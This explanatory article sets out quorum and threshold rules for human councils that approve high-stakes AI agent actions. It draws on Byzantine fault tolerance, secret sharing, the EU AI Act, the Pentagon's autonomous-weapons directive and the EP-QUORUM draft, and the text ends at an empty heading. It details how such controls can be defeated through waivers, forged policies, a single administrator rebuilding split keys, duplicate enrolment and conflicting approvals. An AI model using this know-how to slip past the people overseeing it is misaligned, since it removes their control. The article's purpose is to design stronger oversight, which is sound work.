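# Quorum and threshold rules for human councils that approve high-stakes AI actions

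## What is an approval council, and how can its members fail?

An approval council is a group of people who vote on whether an AI system may carry out an action. The action goes ahead only if the number of yes votes reaches a threshold. This rule is usually written "k of n", meaning that at least k of the n members must approve. An English jury that convicts by ten votes out of twelve is following a 10-of-12 rule.

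Rules of this kind are much older than AI. To launch an American Minuteman missile, two officers must turn separate keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. Some data centres block sensitive commands until a second administrator confirms them. These rules now have a new use because AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, can operate real systems. In May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) observed that organisations increasingly build such agents into mission-critical environments, and published guidance on them with agencies from four other countries. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the guidance calls for human approval of high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.

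### Why one approver is not enough

Suppose "human approval" means approval by one senior engineer. Anyone who deceives, bribes or threatens that engineer, or steals the password, controls every action the AI system needs permission for. And if the engineer is on a long flight when a good and urgent proposal comes in, nobody can approve it. Engineers call this a single point of failure, because one loss is enough to defeat the whole arrangement.

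The cryptographer Adi Shamir described the same problem with secret keys in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). A key kept in one well-guarded place is safe from thieves but can be lost through "a computer breakdown, sudden death, or sabotage". Keeping copies in several places protects against loss but increases the risk of theft and betrayal. Requiring every key holder to take part protects against betrayal but gives each holder a veto that can paralyse the group. A k-of-n rule is a compromise between these. If k and n are chosen well, it lets a large enough majority act while allowing a large enough minority to block.

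Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With padlocks, this takes 462 locks and 252 keys for each scientist. Every group of five must lack the key to some lock that each of the other six can open, and eleven people form 462 different groups of five. Shamir's scheme uses algebra instead. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a curve of degree k − 1. The scheme hides the secret at the height where the curve crosses the vertical axis and gives each person a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any k people can redraw the curve and read off the secret. With k − 1 points, every possible value of the secret remains equally likely, so a group that is one member short knows no more about it than an outsider. A council can use this directly by ensuring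 that the AI system's command has no effect without a digital signature that only k members together can produce.

A k-of-n threshold scheme guarantees that k members' keys took part, but not that the members were right to approve, and most problems with councils arise from this gap. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, written at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, noted that spare parts protect against devices that break at random, whereas a person's failure can be both deliberate and hidden. Redundancy among people therefore usually means requiring two or more of them to agree. Simmons treated k of n as the natural extension of the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, and added that real applications often need more than a bare count. For example, a treaty might require two approvals from a Russian team and two from an American one, so that neither team could act alone, however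 many of its members agreed.

### A council of nine, and its two errors

At a company that runs an electricity grid, a nine-person council might need six votes to approve an AI agent's proposal to install new firmware on every protective relay in the network. These relays disconnect a power line when something goes wrong on it. They cannot go back to the old firmware, so no later vote can reverse the change. If the new firmware is sound, it closes a security hole that attackers could use. If it has a flaw, some lines will stay live when they should disconnect, or disconnect when they should stay live. For cases like this, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide to AI in the computers that run physical equipment, recommends limiting AI's active control of infrastructure without a human in the loop. It also warns that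 problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

Any six members of this council can approve the firmware, so any four can block it by voting no or not voting. A good proposal can still pass with three members absent, provided the other six all approve.

The council can make two kinds of error: a wrong approval, where it approves an action it should have refused, and a wrong refusal, where it fails to approve an action it should have approved. Members can cause a wrong refusal through absence or obstruction as well as by mistakenly voting no. Availability, which engineers call liveness, is the council's ability to approve a good action even when some members are absent or obstructive.

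Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed committees that accept a project when at least k of n members approve it. For a committee of fixed size, a higher k lets through fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm comes from approving a bad proposal or rejecting a good one, and on how often each kind of proposal comes up. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 proposals from the grid agent are sound. Approving everything unread then does more harm than good on average only if a flawed proposal does more than 999 times as much harm as a sound one does good. A permanent flaw in every relay on a grid could well do that much harm.

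For irreversible actions, a wrong approval usually does more harm than a wrong refusal because it can't be undone. If a council wrongly refuses a firmware update, the old firmware stays vulnerable for another week, but the operators can resubmit the proposal with better evidence. However, if attackers are already inside the network and the agent asks to isolate a substation within the hour, a refusal can be just as final as a bad approval, and a council that treats refusal as the safe answer will get that case wrong.

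### Five ways for a member to fail

Distributed computing is the branch of computer science that studies how to make many machines act as one even when some fail. Its two basic kinds of failure are a useful starting point for describing how council members can fail. A machine with a crash fault stops sending messages, and its silence is the only harm it does. A machine with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending false messages and colluding with other faulty machines.

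The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city have to agree by messenger on whether to attack. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, but some generals are traitors, who "may do anything they wish". A procedure is Byzantine fault tolerant if it works whatever the traitors do, as long as there are not too many of them. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes this kind of protection for ensembles of AI components that check one another. The members of an approval council, however, are people, and people can fail in ways that neither class describes well.

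| How the member fails | In the council of nine | Nearest engineering class |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | A member is ill when the vote opens | Crash fault; a close match |
| Control of the account or key by an outsider | A thief votes with a sleeping member's credentials | Byzantine fault; a close match |
| Coercion | A threat makes a member approve against their own judgment | Byzantine fault, for the vote only |
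| Capture | A member hopes for a job with the agent's supplier and goes easy on its proposals | No good match |
| Honest error | A careful member misses the flaw in the firmware | No match |

Absent members can reduce a council's availability, but no number of them can produce a wrong approval. The generals' procedure has the same feature, since a lieutenant who receives no order retreats by default. An adversary who wants to block a good action may still benefit when four members are away.

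An outsider with a stolen key fits the Byzantine class almost perfectly, because the thief can cast any vote and it will carry a valid signature. Asking the key's owner about their character or opinions doesn't help, because the owner may be loyal, competent and unaware that a vote has taken place. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" deals at length with a traitor who tells one general "attack" and another "retreat", but a council with a single official count of the votes largely removes that opportunity.

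Coercion is a threat that makes a member vote against their own judgment. A coerced member is counted with the traitors because an adversary controls the vote. Both are compromised members, and designers write f for the largest number of compromised members that a design assumes. Unlike a traitor, a coerced member would rather vote the other way, so the council may get an honest vote back if the threat goes away or the person making it cannot find out how the member voted. Treating coercion as a Byzantine fault is safe because that model already allows compromised members to do anything, but it omits this preference and the remedies that depend on it.

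### Capture, and the limits of counting traitors

Capture is the lasting influence of an interested party over members, through money, appointment or career. The party may never control a vote. A captured member still reads and weighs proposals but gives the interested party the benefit of the doubt a little too often.

The closest thing to this in the engineering literature is *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005). One of its intended settings was a dormitory of 500 students who back up one another's files. Each student would gain by using the service while quietly providing less storage than they owe the others. No machine is broken and no student is malicious, but all of them have the same temptation, so a designer has no grounds for the usual assumption that only a limited number of participants will be faulty. Aiyer and colleagues therefore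 added a class of "rational" participants, who break the rules exactly when they benefit from doing so, and designed the rules so that participants benefit most by following them.

A council could borrow only part of this remedy, because explicit promises are much easier to police than judgment. If a machine in the backup service signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data, its two signed messages together prove its misconduct, and the other machines can punish it. A captured council member who approves the firmware leaves no such proof, since the vote looks like anyone else's and the member may sincerely believe in it. The model also assumes that rational participants do not collude, and classes those who do as Byzantine. It therefore covers a bloc of members who sell their votes together, but not nine members who each lean slightly towards the same future employer without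 any agreement between them.

### Honest error

An honest member here means one who follows the rules and votes as they judge, rightly or wrongly. The generals' story largely leaves out wrong judgments. Lamport and his co-authors wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not lead the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they declined to define a bad plan. They argued instead that under majority voting a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and that in that case neither choice counts as bad. The loyal generals' opinion is thus the only standard, so the procedure counts as having worked even if every one of them misreads the enemy and votes to attack.

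*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) uses the term "epistemic fault" for a wrong judgment by a participant who obeys every rule of the voting procedure. In the paper's example, several AI validators consider a request to give a read-only account write access to a live system. Each one proves its identity, examines the same evidence, answers on time and signs a single vote. Enough of them approve the request, and the vote passes every procedural check, but the change breaches a boundary that was supposed to keep two parts of the system apart.

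Stricter counting cannot fix this. Suppose there are two versions of the grid example, one in which the firmware is sound and one in which it has a flaw that the evidence file does not show. In both, the same six members read the same file and sign the same approvals. A rule that depends only on who voted and how they voted must give the same answer in both, so if it approves the sound firmware, it also approves the flawed firmware. Telling the two cases apart requires something from outside the vote. He and Yu list the options: a definitive test of the action, a trusted verifier, independent evidence that the action is sound, or a justified limit on how many participants will wrongly approve at once. They were writing about AI validators, but the argument does not depend on the validators being machines.

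A council could count mistaken members as Byzantine and make f a bit larger, since a Byzantine member may do anything, including vote wrongly. He and Yu accept that this may be sound as a cautious simplification. However, f is then hard to choose. An adversary with limited money and time might plausibly reach two members of nine. The number who honestly misread a proposal depends on the proposal, and could be zero for a routine change and nine for one with a well-hidden flaw. Mistaken approvals also add to the compromised votes, so an adversary who controls two members needs only four honest mistakes to reach six approvals.

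### Failures with a shared cause

Two failures are independent if learning of one gives no reason to expect the other. Sah and Stiglitz assume independence when they calculate how often a committee errs. Large councils look very safe under this assumption, because six separate people seldom make the same mistake by coincidence. Failures are not independent when they have a shared cause, which is one event or influence that makes several members fail together. Every kind of failure in the table can have a shared cause. For example, a storm can keep four members from the meeting, one flaw in the company's login system can expose all nine accounts, or the same minister can appoint every member.

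The Byzantine model handles part of this problem. It doesn't assume that traitors act independently, and its guarantees hold even if one person directs them all, as long as there are no more than f. But a shared cause could push their number above f. For honest errors, He and Yu derive a lower limit on the chance of a wrong approval. If some event would lead enough participants to approve the same bad action, a wrong approval is at least as likely as that event. Adding more participants who are open to the same influence does not lower this limit.

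Having people work separately does not prevent this. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by He and Yu, programs that different people had written independently still failed together. On the grid council, the briefing is an obvious possible shared cause. If all nine members judge the firmware from one summary written by the AI agent requesting the change, a single misleading paragraph can influence every vote.

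## Where are several human approvals of AI actions required today, and how are they checked?

The European Union's AI Act includes a two-person rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people from a distance, for example by comparing a face on a station camera with a database of photographs. Article 14(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, bars an organisation using such a system from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

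The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception covers some of the uses where a second check would matter most.

The organisation using the system chooses the two people. According to recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, they can work for the same organisation, one of them can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications. "Separately" means that each person has to do their own check, which seems to rule out a supervisor who just countersigns a colleague's finding. But both people start from the same match, so a blurred photograph with a high similarity score could mislead them both. The Article addresses this mainly by requiring that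 the people overseeing the system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 14(5) fixes the number of confirmations but not the number of people the organisation may ask. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly confirming a false match, two reviewers will both confirm it 1% of the time. If the organisation asks five people and acts on any two confirmations, at least two will confirm the false match about 8% of the time. A literal reading of the paragraph allows both procedures, since it doesn't mention reviewers who disagree.

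The rule does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act moved the start date for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The amending law, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the group includes biometrics and notes that the amendment also clarifies a grace period for some systems.

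If the law classed the grid company's agent as high-risk, Article 14 would require that people can understand, override and stop it. But the Article's two-person rule applies only to biometric identification, and it sets no minimum number of approvers for other uses, so the company could still leave the firmware decision to one engineer.

### Three signatures for an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense requires more signatures, but for a broader decision. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding, or putting it into operational use. Both approvals require the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the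 Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Each stage follows a 3-of-3 rule, so any one official can block the weapon.

Before development, the reviewers check the weapon's design, the risks to people and things that are not targets, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They also check its operators' training and a full legal review.

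The officials approve the weapon rather than each strike, so once in the field it can attack targets that nobody has approved individually. The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify how many people must exercise that judgment. A similar rule for the grid council would be to vote once on installing the AI agent and then let it change firmware without further votes. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

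Semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets, need no senior review. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt, as are some defensive systems, such as one that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship while an operator supervises. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that attacked an enemy's power grid through its software would need none of these approvals.

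The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews. If two of the three reviewers objected to a weapon, the third could request a waiver, and the weapon could then go ahead with the agreement of two people instead of three. A threshold protects against wrong approvals only if every other route to the same action is at least as hard to use.

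The reviewers are not independent of one another either. The president nominates and the Senate confirms all of them. The directive requires them to review each weapon "in coordination", with support from a single working group. The under secretary for policy assigns that group's chair. The three approvals are weaker evidence than three separate judgments, because a mistake in the shared staff work could mislead all three officials. Even so, three officials who discuss a weapon and rely on the same staff work may well reach a better decision than one official would.

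Little public evidence shows how the review works in practice. The trade outlet Breaking Defense reported an official statement that no weapon had been required to go through it as of 2019. The outlet pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or those that did had received waivers. The Pentagon would not comment on reviews of particular weapons in October 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

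The three-signature rule described here comes from the directive's January 2023 text and may change soon. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the same approvers. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, who warned against shortening tests or reducing human judgment.

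### Who signs a release at an AI laboratory?

For an AI laboratory, the comparable decision is whether to release a new model. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave this decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Both worked from the same internal reports on the model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. The company also reported the decision to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company.

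Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and one person, the chief executive or a delegate, made the final decision. The board could reverse that decision.

Under both the 2024 and the 2025 rules, the people who decided worked for the company that stood to gain from the release. Requiring two of them to approve protects well against one person's carelessness or one stolen password, but much less against capture, since both have the same employer and the same reasons to want the model released.

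### How can software check that six people approved?

A grid agent that can act within seconds needs a check that runs on a computer. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) describes one in enough detail to program. Iman Schrock of the company EMILIA Protocol wrote it as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not adopted this one as a standard. Version 04, dated 6 September 2026, expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. A rival draft from July, *counter-sign* (2026), counts approvals differently.

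In EP-QUORUM, an organisation first writes a policy. The grid company's policy would set the threshold at six and include a roster of nine approvers, each with a role such as protection engineer or security officer. It would also bar one person from filling two places and require all the signatures to fall within a set time, by default fifteen minutes from the first signature.

When the agent proposes the firmware change, software computes a hash of the proposal, a short code that changes if even one character of the proposal changes. Each member then receives a one-time request on their own device. They unlock the device, for example with a fingerprint or a PIN, and it signs the request with a key stored there. As Schrock (2026) explains in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, the signed data include the action's hash, the policy that applies and the period for which the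 approval is valid. Because the hash is included, a signature for one version of the firmware can't be used to approve another.

Before the action goes ahead, the system that will carry it out runs a series of checks. These are the main ones when the members can sign in any order:

| Check | What would fail it in the council of nine |
|---|---|
| Every signature is valid | Seven members sign, but one of the signatures is corrupt |
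| Every signature is for this action | A member's signature belongs to last month's firmware |
| Every signer is on the roster, in the right role | A company director with a valid key is not on this council |
| The signers are different people | One member signs twice, or the person who started the request also approves it |
| The keys are different | One phone's key appears under two members' names |
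| The threshold is met | Only five members sign |
| The signatures fall within the window | The sixth signature carries a time sixteen minutes after the first |

If any check fails, or if the software encounters something it does not recognise, it returns "not satisfied" and the action does not go ahead. Engineers call this failing closed. Schrock calls it the only safe default, because the dangerous error is to treat ambiguity as approval. Failing closed is right for the firmware, since the company can fix a corrupt signature and try again. But with an urgent request, such as isolating a substation during an attack, a technical fault in one signature could cause a wrong refusal that nobody can undo.

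The software that collects the signatures runs similar checks as each one arrives, so that it can reject bad ones early. The system that carries out the action still runs the full set of checks, in case someone has tampered with the collecting software. It must also get the policy from its own trusted source. Otherwise an attacker could submit one genuine signature with a forged policy that sets the threshold at one.

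Each approval can be used only once. Checking the signatures alone would not reveal that someone had already used the same six, so the system that acts needs an online record of used approvals, as Schrock (2026) notes in *EP Authorization Receipts*.

The checks on people and keys also have gaps. An organisation can set its policy to switch off the rule that approvers must be different people, even though Schrock's stated goals forbid one person from filling two places. The check for different keys stays on, but someone with two devices could pass it. A member enrolled under two names with two devices passes both checks. Preventing this depends on whoever keeps the directory of members and keys.

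### The time limit, the order of signing, and refusals

The fifteen-minute window limits how long an attacker can exploit an incomplete approval. Without it, once five members had signed, an attacker could spend weeks trying to steal a sixth key. But the window also requires six members to be available within the same fifteen minutes. Members who need longer to study the firmware must do so before anyone signs, or the company must set a longer window. The check relies on the times written in the approvals, and Schrock warns that comparing them does not prevent backdating.

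EP-QUORUM has two modes. Under a 6-of-9 policy, threshold mode lets any six of the nine members approve, in any order. In ordered mode, members sign in the order of the roster, which could be useful if an inspector should sign only after the engineers. But an ordered 6-of-9 policy accepts only the first six people on the roster. Any of those six can block the action by being absent, because the last three cannot take their place.

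In ordered mode, a "six of nine" policy works like a 6-of-6 rule, which greatly reduces availability. If each member independently has a 90% chance of being reachable during the window, at least six of the nine will be reachable about 99% of the time, but the first six will all be reachable only about 53% of the time.

A member can also sign a refusal. Unlike not answering, this leaves a lasting record of who refused, and a refused authorisation can never be approved later. The draft is less clear about how one refusal affects the rest of a 6-of-9 vote. Schrock writes that the organisation relying on the vote can weigh a refusal as adverse evidence, but none of the checks covers refusals. The grid company would need to decide in advance whether six approvals are enough when the other three members have refused.

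### Why version 04 replaced the ordering chain

In ordered mode, an organisation may want proof that each member signed after the one before. Up to version 03, EP-QUORUM used a chain for this, in which each member's approval included a hash of the previous member's "context". The context is the form a member signs, without the signature. The chain did not prove the signing order, because software can prepare all the forms before anyone signs. The inspector could sign before the engineers, and the finished chain would look the same as one signed in the right order.

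In version 04, each approval includes a hash of the previous member's completed approval, with the signature in it. The draft defines this link as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

link(S) = SHA-256(D ‖ S)

Here S is the complete previous approval, D is a fixed label for this version of the method, ‖ joins the two end to end, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. As long as nobody can forge signatures or break the hash function, nobody can compute the link until the previous member has signed. An inspector's approval that contains the right link must therefore have come after the engineer's. Organisations cannot add this proof to old chains by relabelling them, so members who need it have to sign again.

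The new chain shows the order in which the approvals were made, but not when they were made or whether the inspector looked at what the engineer had signed. Schrock does not claim a formal proof of the new design, and the earlier formal analysis covered only a fixed 2-of-2 case. Test programs in three programming languages have to give the same answers, but one team maintains all three, so one misunderstanding could affect them all.

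### What six valid signatures leave open

If every check passes, the company knows that six different enrolled keys signed for one exact action. Schrock notes that members may still have signed without understanding the proposal, under threat, or in collusion, and the draft forbids anyone implementing it to claim that a quorum is collusion-proof. EP-QUORUM does provide a record of who signed, which may deter misconduct and help investigators afterwards, but anyone buying votes or threatening members can also use it to see how each member voted.

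Members may also approve without reading. Schrock warns that adding people can make this worse, because nobody in a large group feels that their own vote decides the matter. The draft therefore limits quorums to rare decisions with serious consequences, and recommends that organisations monitor how quickly members sign and how often they refuse. An approval four seconds after a member opens a long file is good evidence that the member did not read it, but a slow approval is much weaker evidence of reading, because the member may have been doing something else. The software that collects the signatures also records the times, so relying on them requires trusting whoever runs it.

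The collecting software could also show different members different descriptions of the same action, and every signature would still be valid. For important votes in which members sign in turn, Schrock recommends showing each member the earlier signers' decisions. This informs later members' choices but gives up some of the separateness that Article 14(5) asks for. A sixth member who sees five approvals has reason to assume that the others have already checked the firmware.

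### Why shares of a key are not approvals

Many organisations protect an important key by splitting it into shares, as in Shamir's scheme, so that any six of nine shares, for example, can rebuild it. Rebuilding the key proves only that someone combined enough shares, not that six people approved the action, so Schrock forbids presenting it as EP-QUORUM authorisation.

A share is a piece of data, and one person can hold several. An administrator who keeps backups of all nine members' laptops may be able to rebuild the key alone. The shares are also not tied to the firmware update or any other action, so if members combine them to approve one sound update, anyone who copied the rebuilt key could use it to authorise something else. The key's signature would look the same whichever six shares were used, so investigators could not tell from it who took part.

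Some newer methods, called threshold signatures, avoid part of this problem. Each member's device uses its share of the key to compute one piece of a signature for a particular message, so that piece applies to only one action. The full key never exists in one place. In common versions, though, the finished signature still does not reveal which members contributed.

Separate approvals create a good record of who agreed to what, but they don't stop an attacker who can send commands to the relays by another route. The grid company could combine separate approvals with a split key by making the relays accept only commands signed with that key, and requiring each member to approve the exact firmware before their device uses its share of the key.

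## How many compromised members can a threshold rule withstand?

Six valid signatures show that six members' keys were used to approve an action, but an adversary may control some of those members. The number of compromised members a council can withstand depends on its size n, its threshold k and what the adversary wants. The limits are easiest to derive if honest members always approve good actions and refuse bad ones. Real members make mistakes, so these limits describe the best case.

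Suppose an adversary controls f members of the grid council and wants it to approve flawed firmware. All f vote yes and every honest member votes no, so the proposal gets f votes. It fails as long as the threshold is higher than that:

k ≥ f + 1

Now suppose the firmware is sound and the adversary wants to stop it. The compromised members vote no or stay silent, and the n − f honest members vote yes. The proposal passes as long as the threshold is no higher than their number:

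k ≤ n − f

Under the six-of-nine rule, five compromised members cannot pass a bad action alone, and three cannot block a good one. A threshold that meets both conditions for the same f exists only if f + 1 is no larger than n − f, which means

n ≥ 2f + 1

Honest members must be a majority. A council of nine can withstand at most four compromised members, and only if its threshold is five. If the threshold is raised to six, five compromised members can no longer approve an action on their own, but four can block one.

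An absent member withholds a vote just as an obstructive one does. If two compromised members refuse to approve sound firmware, the six-of-nine council can still approve it if one honest member is ill, but not if two are.

Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1 for sharing keys, which is the same limit with f = k − 1. His scheme can survive more damage than that if some pieces are lost and others are copied, because copying a piece does not take it away from its owner. With a threshold of six among eleven, the owners can lose five pieces and still recover the key from the other six, and thieves who have copied five of those six still learn nothing about it. A council gets the same benefit if a thief who copies a member's key can use it only to approve. If the thief can also sign refusals, one stolen key counts against both limits.

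A group of this kind looks after a recovery key for DNSSEC, the system of signatures that lets computers check the internet's address records. The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* quotes a manager at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates those records, as saying that any five of seven key holders could recover the root key after a disaster on both American coasts. This rule withstands up to four corrupt holders trying to recover the key by themselves, and up to two trying to block its recovery. Under a four-of-seven rule both limits would be three, so five-of-seven gives more protection against theft and less against obstruction.

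### Two actions that must not both go ahead

Some actions are safe alone but dangerous together. Suppose two power lines feed a town, and the AI agent asks permission to switch off each of them for maintenance. The town can do without either line, but loses power if both are off. An honest member who approves switching off one line will therefore refuse to approve switching off the other.

Neither inequality so far prevents the council from approving both the north and south requests. Suppose three of the nine members are compromised. Three honest members see the north request first and approve it, while the other three see the south request first and approve that. The compromised members sign both, so each request has six valid approvals.

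With only two compromised members this cannot happen. Two groups of six have twelve places between them, and the council has nine people to fill them, so at least three people must be in both groups. If only two of those three are compromised, the third is an honest member who approved both requests, which honest members don't do. In general, any two approving groups share at least 2k − n members, and that number has to be larger than f:

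2k − n ≥ f + 1

Engineers call this argument quorum intersection, a quorum being any group large enough to act for the whole. The council must also be able to approve good actions, so k can be at most n − f. Putting that value into the inequality gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to

n ≥ 3f + 1

He and Yu state all three threshold conditions for AI validators, with extra terms for honest mistakes. When those terms are zero and n is 3f + 1, the only threshold that works is 2f + 1. A council of seven guarding against two compromised members must therefore set its threshold at five. A council of nine has slightly more choice, as this table shows.

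| Threshold, out of nine | Most compromised members who cannot pass a bad action alone | Most who cannot block a good action | Most who cannot obtain two conflicting approvals | Most for all three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Thresholds of six and seven both withstand two compromised members on all three counts. With a threshold of seven, however, if two members obstruct a good action, all seven honest members must be present and vote for it.

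A bare majority does badly in the fourth column because, under a five-of-nine rule, a single compromised member can join four honest members to approve the north request and the other four to approve the south request.

The argument also depends on honest members knowing that the two requests conflict. Each of He and Yu's validators signs at most one approval for a given place in the sequence of decisions, so the system has to assign both requests to the same place. The grid company could file both under a single item called "next line to leave service". If the agent files them as two unrelated items a week apart, an honest member may approve both, and the overlap between the groups gives no protection.

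### The Byzantine generals

The 3f + 1 limit came from work on computers that have no trusted official to count their votes. Lamport later credited Robert Shostak with a method for four machines and Marshall Pease with extending it to any number. He said the main reason for the 1982 paper, "The Byzantine Generals Problem," was to give the problem a memorable name.

In the smallest version of the problem, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must both do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports being told to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant must attack. By the same reasoning,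 a loyal second lieutenant who is told to retreat must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore send one lieutenant forward and the other back, and no procedure can prevent this with only these three participants.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what the commander told them, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same decision, even if the reports disagree.

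Lamport and colleagues used a reduction to extend the impossibility result from three generals to larger armies. If a procedure let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could each simulate a third of them and use the procedure to cope with one traitor among the three. That is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

All of this assumes that a general can misreport what someone else said. If the commander has to sign each order and nobody can forge the signature, the lieutenants can show each other the orders they received. If they find "attack" and "retreat" over the same signature, they know the commander is a traitor, and both follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. Three generals can then withstand one traitor, and Lamport and colleagues gave a signed procedure that withstands any number of traitors.

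For a council, this result is weaker than it sounds. The signed procedure makes the loyal generals agree on what each general's opinion was, but they still choose the plan by a majority vote on those opinions. If most of the generals are traitors, the traitors can decide the plan and the loyal generals will all follow it. A council therefore still needs at least 2f + 1 members to withstand f compromised ones, even with perfect signatures.

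The signed procedure also requires that generals can detect a missing message, for example because a deadline has passed. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a system for networks like the internet, where a silent machine may be faulty or just slow. The machines sign their messages, but the system still needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones. It must be able to proceed after hearing from n − f of its n machines, because the other f may never answer. But the f silent machines may be honest but slow, in which case f of the machines that answered could be faulty. The n − 2f honest answers must outnumber the f faulty ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

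### Does a council need more than two-thirds?

Lamport and colleagues proved that more than two-thirds of the generals must be *loyal* when messages are unsigned, but not that more than two-thirds of a council must vote yes. The common rule of thumb that any group facing traitors needs "more than two-thirds" doesn't distinguish between these two fractions, which is part of the reason it is wrong as a general rule for councils.

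A council of n members, of whom up to f may be compromised, needs more than (n + f)/2 votes for each approval to rule out conflicting approvals. For a council of 100 that allows for ten compromised members, 56 votes are enough. The six-of-nine rule requires exactly two-thirds of the votes and still rules out conflicting approvals with two compromised members.

Many councils don't need their threshold to provide this protection. If one control room carries out all the switching and keeps a single record of approved actions, it can refuse to switch off the south line when the north line is already out. The council then needs only 2f + 1 members to withstand f compromised ones, so a five-of-nine rule withstands four. The same is true of a jury, which returns one verdict to one judge, and of a board that votes in one room and keeps one set of minutes.

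The 3f + 1 limit matters when approvals can take effect in several places before anyone compares them. Suppose the company has two control rooms, and each acts on any request with six valid signatures. If the connection between them fails, one may switch off the north line while the other switches off the south. Only the overlap between approving groups then prevents a blackout. A council that approves actions by circulating signed documents among several offices has the same problem.

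Such a council can also use the generals' signed procedure. Each control room forwards to the other every approval it receives by a deadline, then waits long enough for the other room's copies to arrive before acting. If approvals conflict, both rooms follow a fixed rule, such as switching off neither line. The smaller limit is then enough again, provided the adversary cannot cut or delay the connection between the rooms. If the council relies on a single record instead, an intruder who erases one entry may get both lines switched off. A council that doesn't trust its record-keeper or its network should plan for 3f + 1.

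deVadoss and Artzt carry the larger limit over to AI safety as a general requirement, with four AI modules to tolerate one faulty one. That is right when the modules have to reach agreement by exchanging messages that may be late or false. But they also allow for a separate component that collects the modules' votes. If that component is trustworthy and the question is whether to allow an action, three modules and a threshold of two can tolerate one fault.

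Castro and Liskov's system uses different thresholds for different decisions. A machine carries out a request only after 2f + 1 machines have committed to its place in the order, which prevents honest machines from carrying out requests in conflicting orders. The user who sent the request accepts the result after f + 1 matching replies, because at least one must come from an honest machine.

### Groups that fail together

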